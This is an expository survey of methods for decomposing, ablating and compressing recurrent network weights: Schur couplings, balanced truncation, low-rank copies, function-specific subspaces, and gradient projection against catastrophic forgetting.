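The Schur decomposition shows how activity passes from one direction to another over time, so researchers can remove these couplings. Singular components and operative dimensions do not show them. Balanced truncation, a method from control theory, ranks directions by their effect on the output as well as by their activity. A third approach leaves W unchanged and trains a new low-rank network to behave like the original.

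### Why eigenvectors make poor components

An eigenvector of W is a pattern that W only stretches or shrinks, by a factor called its eigenvalue. In a linear network each such pattern grows or fades at its own rate, so removing individual eigenvectors works well if they are perpendicular, in which case W is called normal. But in a non-normal matrix they can be almost parallel.

In a linear network of two units, the next state is W times the current one. If W has rows (0.9, 1) and (0, 0.8), unit 2 acts on unit 1 but not the reverse. The eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.8, and the eigenvectors, (1, 0) and (1, −0.1), are less than six degrees apart. The piece of W that belongs to the first eigenvector has rows (0.9, 9) and (0, 0), and the piece that belongs to the second has rows (0, −8) and (0, 0.8).

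Deleting the second piece should remove one fading pattern, but the coupling from unit 2 to unit 1 also rises from 1 to 9. The squared entries of the deleted piece sum to 64.6, while those of W sum to only 2.45, because the two pieces largely cancel.

The Schur decomposition avoids this problem. It writes the matrix as

W = QTQᵀ

The columns of Q are perpendicular patterns of length one, and T lists how strongly each pattern drives the others. T has the eigenvalues on its diagonal, couplings above it and zeros below it, so each pattern can drive only the patterns before it. A pair of complex eigenvalues, which produces a rotation, takes up a two-by-two block. The two-unit matrix above already has this form, with a coupling of 1. The squared entries of T add up to the squared weight of W, so each block of couplings accounts for a definite share of that total.

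Deleting a coupling from T leaves the eigenvalues unchanged but can greatly change the behaviour. If unit 2 starts at 1 and unit 1 at 0, unit 1 climbs to about 2.7 over six steps before it fades. Without the coupling, it stays at 0. *Non-normal Recurrent Neural Network (nnRNN)* (2019) makes the general point that a normal and a non-normal matrix with the same eigenvalues behave alike in the long run but can differ greatly at first.

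These couplings can form chains that are invisible in the raw weights. *Nonnormal amplification in random balanced neuronal networks* (2012) describes them as feedforward connections hidden in W. Training can also create them. In *Improved memory in recurrent neural networks with sequential non-normal dynamics* (2019), networks started from orthogonal matrices, which are normal, and every network that learned its task became non-normal. Sorting the units by when their response to a single pulse peaked revealed a chain.

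### Removing couplings from trained networks

Dräger (2026), in *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space*, used the Schur form for ablation in tanh networks with one recurrent layer. He ordered the patterns by eigenvalue magnitude and put those with at least 90% of the largest magnitude into a leading group. This divides the couplings into three blocks: those within the leading group, those within the remaining group, and those from the remaining group to the leading one. He then set one or more blocks to zero, rebuilt W, and ran the network with its original input and readout weights.

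In the copy task, the network receives eight symbols, each made of eight values of +1 or −1. The input then stops, and the network has to keep replaying the sequence. Accuracy is the share of values with the right sign over the first 128 replayed symbols, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows results for a 72-unit network that started from an orthogonal matrix.

| Couplings removed | Replay accuracy |
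|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| Within the remaining group | 1.00 |
| Within the leading group | 0.88 |
| From the remaining group to the leading group | 0.64 |
| All three blocks | 0.62 |

The harmless block is small. The leading group contained 64 of the 72 dimensions, leaving eight for the remaining group. Eight patterns have at most 28 one-way couplings among them, of the 2,556 possible in the whole matrix. It is therefore less surprising that this network could lose the block than the comparison of 1.00 with 0.64 suggests.

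A second 72-unit network, which Dräger's training method kept normal throughout, also replayed the sequence perfectly. It had almost no couplings to remove, so the ablations changed nothing. The copy task therefore does not require these couplings, although the first network's solution depended on them.

Dräger then trained 64-unit networks on the flip-flop task, sine generation and context-dependent integration. He measured error as the fraction of the target's variance that the output fails to explain, so a network that always gave the average target would score 1. The full networks scored about 0.01 or less. Removing the couplings within the remaining group, which had been harmless in copying, raised the error by only 0.05 in the flip-flop task, but by 0.94 in integration and 2.08 in sine generation. The integration networks then did about as badly as a constant output, and the sine networks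 did worse.

The effects were large for the amount of weight removed. Dräger also reports the error per unit of removed weight, and his averages for sine generation allow a rough estimate of how much weight each removal took away. By this estimate, the couplings from the remaining group to the leading group held less than 1% of the squared weight, but removing them raised the error by 1.73.

One weakness of the comparison across tasks is that the block names do not refer to fixed parts of a network. The eigenvalues of each trained matrix determine which patterns belong to which group, so "within the remaining group" can mean couplings among eight patterns in one network and among many more in another. Moving the 90% cutoff to 85% or 95% made no difference in the two copying networks, but they were the only networks checked this way.

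### Preserving function on a task's inputs

Dräger defines what it means for such a change to preserve the function. Let f be the map from input sequences to output sequences that the trained network computes, f̃ the map after the removal, and d a measure of the average difference between them over the task's inputs. The removal is an ε-stabiliser on that task if

d(f, f̃) ≤ ε

A removal counts as a candidate invariance if it also takes away a non-negligible share of the weight. This second condition rules out trivial cases, such as deleting couplings already close to zero.

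Exact symmetries, such as renumbering a network's units along with their connections, change W but leave the output the same for every possible input. An ε-stabiliser preserves the output only approximately and only for the inputs used to compute d. The choice of those inputs can matter a lot. Hawes and Nolan's low-rank agents, for example, failed at speeds not used in training.

Dräger cautions that the copying results in the table come from a single network, that the other tasks had three random seeds each, and that all the networks had between 56 and 72 units. He tested no gated networks or large sequence models. He also notes that the tasks are low-dimensional, so a block may seem not to matter only because the network's activity never reaches the directions the block reads from. His experiments do not distinguish this explanation from the possibility that the coupling has no role in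 the computation. One could distinguish them by calculating the recurrent input that each block contributes at the states the network visits, as the operative-dimension method does for single directions.

### Ranking directions by input and output

Balanced truncation takes the output into account when dividing the matrix, unlike the Schur blocks and the operative dimensions. According to *Nonlinear balanced truncation model reduction through scalable Taylor series* (Corbin and Kramer, 2026), Moore formalised the method for linear systems in 1981, building on Kalman's work on the smallest system that can produce a given relation between inputs and outputs.

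For a linear network with xₜ₊₁ = Wxₜ + Buₜ and output zₜ = Yxₜ, the method uses two matrices called Gramians. The controllability Gramian describes how strongly the inputs drive each direction of the state:

G_c = BBᵀ + W(BBᵀ)Wᵀ + W²(BBᵀ)(Wᵀ)² + …

If the inputs are random noise with variance one, this is the covariance of the state. The observability Gramian describes how strongly each direction affects the output:

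G_o = YᵀY + Wᵀ(YᵀY)W + (Wᵀ)²(YᵀY)W² + …

If the network starts at state x and receives no further input, xᵀG_o x is the sum of its squared outputs from then on. Both sums are finite only if the network is stable, meaning that all eigenvalues of W have magnitude less than 1.

The Hankel singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of G_cG_o. A direction has a large value only if the inputs drive it and it affects the output. Balanced truncation chooses state coordinates in which the two Gramians are equal and diagonal, with the Hankel singular values on the diagonal. It then deletes the coordinates with the smallest values, along with their input and output weights. *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* (Chahine, Rus and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard guarantee that the reduced network is stable and that its output error over a whole sequence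 is at most twice the sum of the deleted values, multiplied by the size of the input.

Suppose two independent states both keep 90% of their value at each step, and each has its own input and output. Each entry of a Gramian is then the squared gain divided by 0.19, which is 1 − 0.9².

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input gain | 1 | 0.1 |
| Output gain | 0.01 | 1 |
| Controllability | 5.3 | 0.053 |
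| Observability | 0.00053 | 5.3 |
| Hankel singular value | 0.053 | 0.53 |

State 1 has a hundred times the variance of state 2, but state 2 has ten times the effect on output. When each receives a constant input of 1, state 1 settles at 10 and contributes 0.1 to its output, while state 2 settles at 1 and contributes 1. Deleting state 1 causes an error of 0.1, close to the guaranteed limit of 0.105.

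Operative dimensions give the opposite order. The recurrent input is 0.9 times the state, so state 1 accounts for 99% of the input's squared length and ranks first. A rank-one reduction would keep the memory of state 1 and erase that of state 2, reducing state 2's output from 1 to 0.1.

The operative order also depends on the scale of the states. Dividing state 1 by 100 and multiplying its output gain by 100 leaves the network's output and the Hankel singular values unchanged, but reverses the order because state 1 now has the smaller signal. In a tanh network, such rescaling does change the behaviour, because a smaller signal stays in the nearly linear part of the curve.

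Balanced truncation also detects redundancy. If the two states shared one input and one output, they would always rise and fall together, and a single state could replace them. One Hankel singular value would be 0.58 and the other zero. Scoring each state separately would not reveal the redundancy.

Operative dimensions are meant to preserve the network's path through state space, which is useful for studying how it computes. Balanced truncation instead preserves the chosen outputs and can discard activity that a researcher wants to explain.

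### State-space models

Most recent uses of balanced truncation in machine learning concern state-space models, which are recurrent networks with linear updates within each layer and nonlinear operations between layers. If the update weights are also fixed, the theory applies exactly to each layer, but its guarantee covers only that layer's output, not the whole model's.

Chahine and colleagues truncated such layers during training. At intervals, they computed the Hankel singular values, dropped the directions whose values made up a small share of the total, and continued training. One task was CIFAR10, a set of small photographs that the network reads as a sequence. In one setting, the layers shrank from 384 dimensions to about 93, and the model reached 85.7% accuracy, compared with 86.5% for the full model. Models that started with about 93 dimensions reached only 81.8%. On some other tasks,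 small models did about as well as large ones, and starting large brought no benefit. The CIFAR10 result fits the earlier evidence that extra dimensions can help a network learn a computation that does not need them afterwards.

Ordinary training does not always concentrate the computation in a few directions. Schwerdtner, Berman and Peherstorfer (2025) found in *Hankel Singular Value Regularization for Highly Compressible State Space Models* that the Hankel singular values of normally trained layers declined slowly, and that truncating these layers after training damaged accuracy. When they added a penalty on the sum of these values during training, the layers became up to ten times more compressible. Chahine and colleagues' result differs partly because they truncated early, so the rest of training could repair the damage.

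Mamba-2, a type of state-space model for language, is harder to analyse because its weights depend on the input. Its recurrent step multiplies the whole state by a single number, so it has no matrix of couplings like W. Reducing it means keeping fewer directions of the state. *Balanced State Subspaces with Spectral Rank Allocation for Mamba-2 State Compression* (Shang, Cao and Han, 2026) estimated Gramians from the vectors the model uses to write to and read from its state on sample texts.

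In models with 130 million to 2.7 billion parameters, a single direction typically held 87–93% of the state's squared size. It lay close to the average of everything the model wrote to the state, so it acted as a running mean of the text and carried little specific content. The output also depended on many weaker directions, as in the two-state example, although here the strong direction had some use. In more than half of the layers, the balanced ranking also put a direction close to this average first.

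When Shang and colleagues halved the state and divided the remaining dimensions among layers according to their Hankel singular values, perplexity rose by 0.3 on average, compared with 1.6 for an earlier method that scores each coordinate separately. Their reduced models kept 97% of the original models' ability to recall a five-digit number from earlier in the text.

At a quarter of the original size, how dimensions were divided among layers mattered most. Giving every layer the same number preserved 5% of the recall, while dividing them by Hankel singular values preserved 77%. In the smallest model, two divisions differed by only 2% in perplexity but sixfold in recall. The division that was better for recalling numbers did not help the models predict the last word of a passage, a task that depended on other layers. A ranking that considers the output can still undervalue a direction if only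 one of the model's functions depends on it.

### Limits for nonlinear networks

In a tanh network, the effect of a direction depends on the current state, so no single pair of Gramians describes the whole network. The nonlinear theory that Corbin and Kramer use replaces the Gramians with two functions of the state. One gives the least input energy needed to reach a state from rest, and the other gives the output energy the system produces if it starts in that state and receives no input. The coordinates that balance these functions are curved.

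The theory requires a stable resting state and applies only in a region of unknown size around it. In Corbin and Kramer's model of a pendulum, the curved coordinates folded over themselves far from rest, so different states could receive the same coordinates. The theory also requires all Hankel singular values at the resting state to be distinct and greater than zero, but the directions with values of zero are the ones one would most like to remove. Corbin and Kramer consider this requirement a greater obstacle than computing time. They reached 768 dimensions with a model of a bending beam, but had to give the beam artificial inputs and outputs to meet the requirement.

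The two recurring tasks do not fit these conditions well. An integration network has two endpoints instead of one resting state, and disturbances along its line attractor hardly fade. If a disturbance in some direction keeps a fraction λ of its size at each step, both Gramians contain the factor 1/(1 − λ²) for that direction. This factor is about 5 for λ = 0.9 and 500 for λ = 0.999, and it grows without bound as λ approaches 1. In the sine-wave network, disturbances around the central fixed point grow, so the sums diverge. Ending the sums with the trial keeps them finite, but the guarantee above assumes the full sums.

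A simpler compromise is to find the directions with the linear method but keep the nonlinear equations. Corbin and Kramer tried this on a double pendulum reduced from four dimensions to two. The error in the tip's vertical position was 1.61 with a fully linear model, 0.031 with the compromise, and only slightly lower, 0.026, with curved coordinates. In the beam, however, the linear directions lost the lengthwise motion entirely, and only curved coordinates preserved it.

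One can also estimate the two quantities from a trained network's activity. *Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability-Observability Tests* (2026) does this for each layer of a deep network, using the covariance of the activity in place of the controllability Gramian and the sensitivity of the output to that activity in place of the observability Gramian. In a recurrent network, this sensitivity would have to include a state's effect on all later outputs. Computing it at the same sampling locations as the operative dimensions would show how many of those dimensions have little effect on the output. Like the operative dimensions, a ranking based on these estimates would depend on the sampled states and come without a guarantee.

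### Training a low-rank copy

Instead of selecting parts of W, Valente and colleagues train a new network. They record the activity of the original in each task condition and give the copy a recurrent matrix of fixed rank, built from vectors m and n. Gradient descent then adjusts these vectors and the input weights to minimise

Σ (tanh(x) − tanh(x̂))²

where x is the state of a unit in the original, x̂ is the state of the matching unit in the copy, and the sum runs over all units, time steps and conditions. They repeat this with higher ranks until the fit stops improving. The correct answers play no part in the training. To test whether the copy performs the task, they attach the original readout weights to it.

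The rank-one copy for the context-dependent task was simple enough for Valente and colleagues to propose a mechanism. They found two groups of units with strong weights from the context cues. A cue moves a group's units to a steeper or flatter part of the tanh curve, so they respond more or less to the other inputs. Changing the context therefore changes which group passes on its signal.

They then tested this mechanism in the original network. In the copy, silencing either group of units damaged performance in only one context, a different one for each group. Silencing the same units in the full-rank original had the same effects, although the groups did not stand out in its weights. This is much stronger evidence than a good fit, because the copy predicted the effect of an intervention absent from its training data.

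### Why a good copy does not locate the function

A copy has to produce the right recurrent input only for the activity it was fitted to, and many matrices can do this. Suppose units 1 and 2 always have the same activity. Unit 3 then receives the same input whether it reads from unit 1 with strength 2, from unit 2 with strength 2, or from both with strength 1. Recording normal activity can't distinguish these three networks, but silencing unit 1 can.

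This ambiguity is much greater in a larger network. If the activity of 100 units spans ten dimensions, each unit's incoming weights can change in 90 independent ways without affecting its recurrent input. The activity therefore determines only 1,000 independent combinations of the 10,000 weights in W. *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* therefore calls inferring connections from function an ill-posed problem.

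*JEDI* (2026), a method for fitting recurrent networks to neural recordings, requires a low rank to narrow the choice of matrices. A successful fit shows that a low-rank network can produce the same activity, but not that the original weights have low rank, because the researcher imposed that constraint. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) notes that low-rank networks can often reproduce the activity of networks trained on behavioural tasks, even when the trained networks' own matrices have high rank.

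In another experiment, Valente and colleagues fitted copies to random subsets of the original units, and rank-one copies still worked well with as few as 1% of them. The original network computes with all its units, so even if such a small copy is functionally equivalent, its weights cannot show where the original holds the function.

With recordings from animals, the original weights are unknown, so the fitted weights can't be checked against them. Valente and colleagues fitted rank-one networks to recordings that Mante and colleagues made from two monkeys. On conditions left out of the fitting, the networks explained 66% of the variance for the first monkey and 57% for the second. In the network fitted to the first monkey, silencing the 570 of 727 units with small weights hardly affected performance. This suggests that a minority of neurons is responsible for most of the monkey's performance,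 but testing it would require silencing neurons in the animal.

These fits used averaged activity and a copy without noise. Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data*, included noise in the fitted network. The noise can account for some of the variation between trials that would otherwise require extra dynamics. On several recordings, they obtained lower-dimensional dynamics than the best earlier methods. They also found an efficient way to calculate all the fixed points of networks with piecewise-linear units, which makes the copies easier to analyse. The weights remain ambiguous even with a better fit to noisy data.

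The ambiguity also matters when a network learns a new task, because features of the weights that have no effect on activity can still affect learning. A copy that performs one task perfectly may therefore learn the next differently from the original, or forget the first sooner. *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* proposes training a network on a new task and using the course of its learning to infer features of the weights that its activity did not reveal.

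## Matching components to functions

The operative dimensions described so far come from all of a task's conditions together. But a network trained on context-dependent integration performs a different function in each context. To test whether each function uses its own part of W, Krause and colleagues computed separate operative dimensions from different groups of sampling locations.

### Dimensions for one context or one choice

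Each context includes 60 of the 120 sampling locations, and so does each choice. Krause and colleagues computed one set of dimensions for each context, pooling both choices, and one for each choice, pooling both contexts.

They first measured the angles between dimensions from different sets. The two context sets were only weakly aligned, and the two choice sets more strongly. They then rebuilt W from the first k column dimensions of one set and measured the error on each type of trial. Dimensions from one context performed poorly in the other, but dimensions from one choice worked fairly well for the other choice. They concluded that the network integrates evidence through different weight subspaces in the two contexts and reuses weights across choices. This agrees with the separate line attractor that Mante and colleagues found for each context, since the dynamics stay similar all along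 each line.

The performance test is stronger evidence than the angles, which compare only one pair of dimensions at a time. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) span the same plane as (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, yet the line along each vector in one pair is 45 degrees from the line along each vector in the other. Two sets of dimensions can therefore look only partly aligned even if they span the same space. The performance test avoids this problem because it keeps a whole set at once.

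### What the activity already determines

The column dimensions of a context are the principal components of Wr at the states visited in that context, so contexts with different activity will tend to have different dimensions. Without noise, the network equation gives

Wr = τẋ + x − Bu

The right-hand side contains only the state's path and the external input, so anyone who knew both could compute each context's column dimensions without looking at W.

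The contrast between contexts and choices can also follow from the shape of the paths. Suppose the recurrent input is c₁ + t l₁ in context 1 and c₂ + t l₂ in context 2, where all four vectors are perpendicular to one another. Each c is constant, each l is the direction in which the input changes as evidence builds up, and t runs from 0 to 1 for choice 1 and from 0 to −1 for choice 2. The locations for choice 1 then span all four vectors, and so do those for choice 2, because reversing a vector doesn't change the line it spans. The locations for context 1 span only c₁ and l₁, and those for context 2 span only c₂ and l₂. The choices therefore share every dimension and the contexts share none, just because the two choices lie on opposite halves of the same lines.

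The two comparisons are also unequal, because the set for choice 1 includes states from both contexts, whereas the set for context 1 includes none from context 2. A fairer test would use only the 30 locations that belong to both context 1 and choice 1, then run the reduced network on the other choice in context 1 and on choice 1 in context 2.

Analysing activity alone can produce a similar picture. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* describes a recurrent network trained on a version of the task with a delay. Its activity followed separate paths in the two contexts, and the network integrated evidence in two orthogonal subspaces that intersect.

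Analyzing the weights still adds to a comparison of states, because it excludes the activity that external inputs supply directly. In the rank-one copies that Valente and colleagues fitted, the context input changes the state, but the recurrent weights drive activity along the same column dimension, the vector m, in both contexts. The task therefore doesn't require separate subspaces, although the networks that Krause and colleagues trained have them.

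Showing that learning arranged W to keep the contexts apart would require a baseline. A large random matrix whose entries have variance 1/N roughly preserves angles. With 100 units, multiplying two activity vectors by such a matrix typically changes the cosine of the angle between them by about 0.1 or less. If the activities in two contexts are nearly perpendicular, almost any such matrix will therefore give nearly perpendicular column dimensions. Researchers could apply the starting weights W₀ to the trained network's activity and measure how far apart the resulting subspaces are. If they were as far apart as with the trained W, the separation would come from the activity. If the trained W separated them further, learning would have added to the separation.

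A second control is to supply c₂, the constant part of the recurrent input, as a constant extra input to the network rebuilt from the dimensions of context 1. This reduced network loses most of c₂, which may shift its units to the wrong part of the tanh curve. The control would show whether the network fails in context 2 because of this shift or because it lacks the directions for integrating evidence.

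Neither control would show which dimensions the contexts share. If context 1 needs directions a and b, and context 2 needs a and c, each set fails in the other context, but deleting direction a destroys both functions. To identify shared dimensions, one would have to delete one context's dimensions from the full matrix and test both contexts.

### No obvious specialisation in single units

Krause and colleagues also checked whether individual units served specific functions. At each sampling location, they reduced W to its local operative dimensions and calculated how strongly each unit drove the others and how much recurrent input it received. They did the same with the weights alone, ignoring activity. They found no units that specialised in one context or choice on any of these measures. The values changed abruptly even between similar times and conditions, and every unit seemed to be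 at least partly involved throughout.

These measures are simple, and the researchers note that a more detailed analysis might find structure. For instance, the measure of a unit's output ignores its sign, so it doesn't distinguish units that support the recurrent input from units that oppose it. The two groups of units that Valente and colleagues silenced did not stand out in the weights either, although each mattered in only one context. *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating* also reports non-random population structure in a network trained on a context-dependent task, although the network's stimulus and readout weights were random and stayed fixed.

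### Dynamical motifs and clusters of units

In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) started from the dynamics instead of the weights. They trained each network on 15 tasks that involve remembering, comparing or categorising stimuli, with a rule input indicating the current task. In MemoryPro, for example, the network has to respond in the direction of a remembered stimulus, and in MemoryAnti, in the opposite direction.

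A dynamical motif is a pattern of dynamics, organised around fixed points, that carries out one part of a computation. A ring attractor, for example, is a circle of fixed points that can store a direction. To test whether two tasks share a motif, Driscoll and colleagues changed the rule input from one task's value to the other's in steps of 5% and located the fixed points at each step. If the relevant fixed points moved smoothly and kept their stability, they considered the motif shared. Tasks that required remembering a direction shared a ring attractor, and two categorisation tasks shared the fixed points that move the state away from the category boundary. If the fixed points jumped or changed stability, the tasks could still share a motif, because the fixed points might have moved smoothly along another route between the inputs.

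They then looked for the units that produce each motif. They divided every task into periods, such as stimulus, memory and response, and measured how much each unit's activity varied across stimuli in each period. Units with similar profiles formed clusters. They silenced clusters by setting their units' output to zero. In a 128-unit network, silencing one cluster impaired only tasks with a delayed response. During MemoryPro, the network's state still moved to nearly the same place while the stimulus was on, but the ring attractor no longer rotated into the directions that the readout uses. Silencing another cluster impaired tasks that required the opposite response but hardly changed the fixed points in MemoryPro.

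The clusters did not match the motifs perfectly. The number of clusters depends on where one cuts a hierarchical tree, and for two of the memory motifs the researchers had to silence two neighbouring clusters together.

### Why positive activity favours groups of units

These clusters appeared in networks whose activation functions allow only positive activity. Networks with tanh units had a similar organisation of task periods, but Driscoll and colleagues concluded that the clusters in these networks did not correspond to individual units.

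The difference makes sense if functions that could interfere with one another need perpendicular patterns of activity. The patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular even though both use both units. If activity can't be negative, two patterns are perpendicular only when no unit is active in both, because any shared unit adds a positive product that nothing can cancel. The functions then need different units. Driscoll and colleagues note that their training penalised strong activity, which also favours this solution.

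In *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity*, Ostojic and Fusi (2023) distinguish geometry from modularity. Geometry is the arrangement of activity patterns, which stays the same when the axes are rotated, while modularity is the grouping of units with similar properties. A network can have both, and the same distinction applies to its weights. Operative dimensions describe geometry, so they can identify a function spread over every unit. Clusters are easier to interpret and silence, but they describe the network well only if its functions align with the unit axes.

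Training can encourage such alignment. In *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025), penalizing the information shared between two groups of units led each group to connect strongly to a different output. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) finds task-selective groups of individual weights after sparse training, though in feedforward networks, which have no recurrent dynamics to preserve.

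### Comparing units with subspaces in the same network

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, compared the two descriptions. They divided a network's state in three ways, each time into one part for each of two functions and a remainder. The first method assigns whole units to functions. The second rotates the axes before dividing the state, so the parts are perpendicular subspaces that can each be spread over many units. The third allows any invertible linear map, within a limit on how much it distorts the state, so the subspaces need not be perpendicular.

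They trained the rotations and linear maps so that each part of the state contained enough information for its own function. They then set one part to zero at every time step and ran the network on new trials. Their index of separation is

min(own losses) − max(other losses)

or zero if this is negative. An own loss is the drop in accuracy on the function whose part they removed, and an other loss is the drop on the function they meant to spare. If each removal lowers accuracy by 0.4 on its own function and by 0.1 on the other, the index is 0.3.

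The table shows results for 256-unit networks. The first two rows are for networks trained on 11 tasks. For these networks, the two functions were responding opposite to a stimulus and choosing the stronger of two stimuli.

| Network and functions | Whole units | Rotated axes | Any linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive activity (softplus), two unrelated tasks | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh, two unrelated tasks | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
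| Tanh, two contexts of the integration task | about 0 | about 0 | 0.28 |

A learned assignment of units raised the second result in the whole-units column only to 0.08. In the integration task, removal using a linear map with 15 dimensions per context reduced accuracy on motion from about 87% to near chance, while accuracy on colour fell by less than 4%. The reverse removal reduced accuracy on colour much more than on motion.

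A linear map can separate some signals that a rotation cannot. Suppose a motion signal a lies along (1, 0) and a colour signal b along (1, 1), so the state is (a + b, b). Removing the direction (1, 0) leaves (0, b), which loses half of the colour signal's squared length. A linear map can use a and b themselves as coordinates, and setting a to zero then leaves the full colour signal, (b, b). Two functions can therefore be separable even if their directions overlap, so the angles between subspaces are not enough to determine separability.

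With enough freedom, a linear map might create a separation that the network does not use. Saha and colleagues tested for this in ten integration networks. The trained maps had an average index of 0.26, compared with 0.001 for random maps with the same distortion and 0.01 for maps trained on shuffled answers. The method also failed to separate tasks that share a computation. One such pair required choosing the stronger of two stimuli, with and without a delay between them. The best index for this pair was 0.05 in the networks with positive activity and zero in the tanh networks, as expected if both tasks use the same motif.

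These tests also show that a direction can contain information even when the network does not rely on that direction. The single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion signal explained 77% of the variance in signal strength, but removing that direction changed accuracy by less than 0.5%.

The results support using subspaces for tanh networks like those of Krause and colleagues. However, Saha and colleagues removed parts of the state, including activity supplied by the inputs, so their subspaces aren't components of W. Their unit groups in the integration task also had at most 50 units each. The groups that Valente and colleagues silenced came from a fitted model, and nobody has tried both methods on the same network.

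### From a subspace to a mechanism

A function-specific set of column dimensions identifies the output directions of W that one function requires in the sampled conditions. Testing the set on other functions shows which of them can work using the same directions. The set does not correspond to a separate group of connections, because each dimension can involve every unit. Hawes and Nolan likewise describe the connectivity behind the main dynamics and the connectivity behind precision in navigation agents as coexisting over the same neurons.

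The directions alone don't reveal the dynamics. In the memory tasks of Driscoll and colleagues, the ring attractor is perpendicular to the readout during the delay and rotates towards it when the response begins. A comparison of subspaces could classify these as two functions, even though the fixed points form a single ring that moves. Two contexts can also use the same directions for different dynamics, because the context input changes the slope of each unit's response, which changes the effect of the weights.

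Finding fixed points for every task takes a lot of work, and there may be no easy substitute. *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* (2026) applied a faster diagnostic, based on how the inputs change the geometry of learning, to a 15-task network. The diagnostic could locate these changes, but according to the paper, showing that tasks reuse a motif would still require analysing each task's dynamics.

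Explaining a mechanism also requires specifying how the signals affect one another. In *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, Langdon and Engel (2025) fitted a small circuit of interacting task variables to networks trained on context-dependent decisions. In this circuit, the representation of the context inhibits responses to the irrelevant input. They then changed the original networks' connections in patterns derived from the circuit, and behaviour changed as predicted. A similar experiment with operative dimensions would weaken only the part of W that reads the context signal and writes to one context's dimensions, then test whether the network starts to respond to the input it should ignore.

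## Protecting used subspaces while learning new tasks

Training a network on a new task often ruins its performance on earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. If the network performs an earlier task with a few known directions of its weight matrix, one could protect that task by keeping changes out of those directions during new training. Krause and colleagues (2022) proposed that operative dimensions could help prevent catastrophic forgetting. *Organizing recurrent network dynamics by task-computation to enable continual learning* (Duncker, Driscoll and colleagues, 2020) had already introduced a learning rule that protects closely related subspaces.

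### Why small weight changes can ruin an old task

A recurrent network applies the same matrix at every time step, so the effect of a changed weight can build up over a trial. Suppose a linear unit stores a value by feeding back to itself with a weight of 1. If training on another task lowers this weight to 0.99, the unit loses 1% of the value in one step but 63% in 100 steps. If the weight rises to 1.01, the value grows to 2.7 times its original size in 100 steps. A small change can also send the state towards the wrong attractor, as in the integration network that reversed its choice at k = 61.

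### Projecting the gradient on both sides

The networks of Duncker and colleagues follow

r_{t+1} = φ(Wr_t + Bu_t + ξ_t)

where φ is the ReLU function and ξ is noise. The recurrent and input weights together form one matrix, M = [W B], and the activity and external input form one list, z = (r, u). The total input to the units, apart from noise, is then Mz. Let Z be the matrix whose columns are the lists z from all the tasks learned so far, and let G be the gradient of the new task's error with respect to M. Plain gradient descent would change M by −ηG, where η is the learning rate. The new rule changes it by

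ΔM = −η P_out G P_in

with

P_in = (I + ZZᵀ/α)⁻¹ and P_out = (I + MZ(MZ)ᵀ/α)⁻¹

where α is a small constant. The right-hand factor, P_in, suppresses changes that read from directions the old tasks used. The left-hand factor, P_out, suppresses changes that write to directions the old tasks wrote to. The method does not need the old trials themselves. It needs only ZZᵀ, a table of fixed size that grows by simple addition after each task.

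To see why P_in protects an old task, take a direction p of length one that is an eigenvector of ZZᵀ with eigenvalue λ, which measures how much the old tasks used that direction. Then

P_in p = α/(α + λ) × p

If λ is much larger than α, the result is close to zero. When this holds for all the directions that make up the old activity, P_in z is close to zero for every old z, and

(M + ΔM)z = Mz − η P_out G P_in z ≈ Mz

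The network therefore takes the same next step as before when it starts from an old state with an old input. That step leads to another old state, where the same argument applies, so the whole path through the trial stays the same unless noise pushes the state into directions that Z does not cover. *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning* (2023) gives the one-step version of this argument for network layers in general.

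The argument does not depend on P_out, the left-hand factor, so the right-hand factor would be enough if the projection were perfect and there were no noise. P_out keeps the new task's connections from driving the directions that the old tasks depend on, which limits the damage when activity leaks through the right-hand factor.

### An example with two units

Suppose the old task reads from and writes to only unit 1. There is no external input, W has rows (1.5, 0) and (0, 0), and the activity is (0.4, 0), so the recurrent input is (0.6, 0). With a very small α, both projections keep only a vector's unit 2 component.

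Suppose plain gradient descent on a new task produces a weight change with rows (0.1, −0.2) and (0.3, 0.5). In the old state, the recurrent input would then become (0.64, 0.12), so unit 1 would get too much input and unit 2 would switch on. The table shows which connections can still change under each projection.

| Connection | Proposed change | Right-hand only | Left-hand only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
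| Unit 1 to unit 1 | 0.1 | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| Unit 1 to unit 2 | 0.3 | blocked | free | blocked |
| Unit 2 to unit 1 | −0.2 | free | blocked | blocked |
| Unit 2 to unit 2 | 0.5 | free | free | free |

With the right-hand projection alone, the old recurrent input stays at (0.6, 0). But if noise raises the activity of unit 2 to 0.1, the new connection from unit 2 to unit 1 changes the input to (0.58, 0.05). With both projections, the input is (0.6, 0.05), so unit 1 receives the same input as before. The left-hand projection alone would fail even without noise, because the old activity would drive unit 2 through the new connection from unit 1.

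### Four tasks in sequence

Duncker and colleagues tested the rule on four tasks: MemoryPro, MemoryAnti, DelayPro and DelayAnti. Driscoll and colleagues also used the first two. The Pro tasks require a response towards the stimulus, and the Anti tasks require one in the opposite direction. In the Delay tasks, the stimulus stays on, so the network does not have to remember it. A rule input again indicates the current task, and all four tasks use the same output channels.

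Five networks per method learned the four tasks one after another, without returning to earlier ones. Under plain gradient descent, performance on an old task collapsed soon after training began on a task with the opposite response. Elastic weight consolidation and synaptic intelligence, two established methods that penalise changes to important weights, also failed to keep performance high on all four tasks. Networks trained with the two-sided projection performed well on all four, although networks trained on all the tasks at once did slightly better.

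The dynamics also changed little. The researchers located each task's fixed points before and after later training, and every angle they measured between the old and new fixed-point structures was below 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees.

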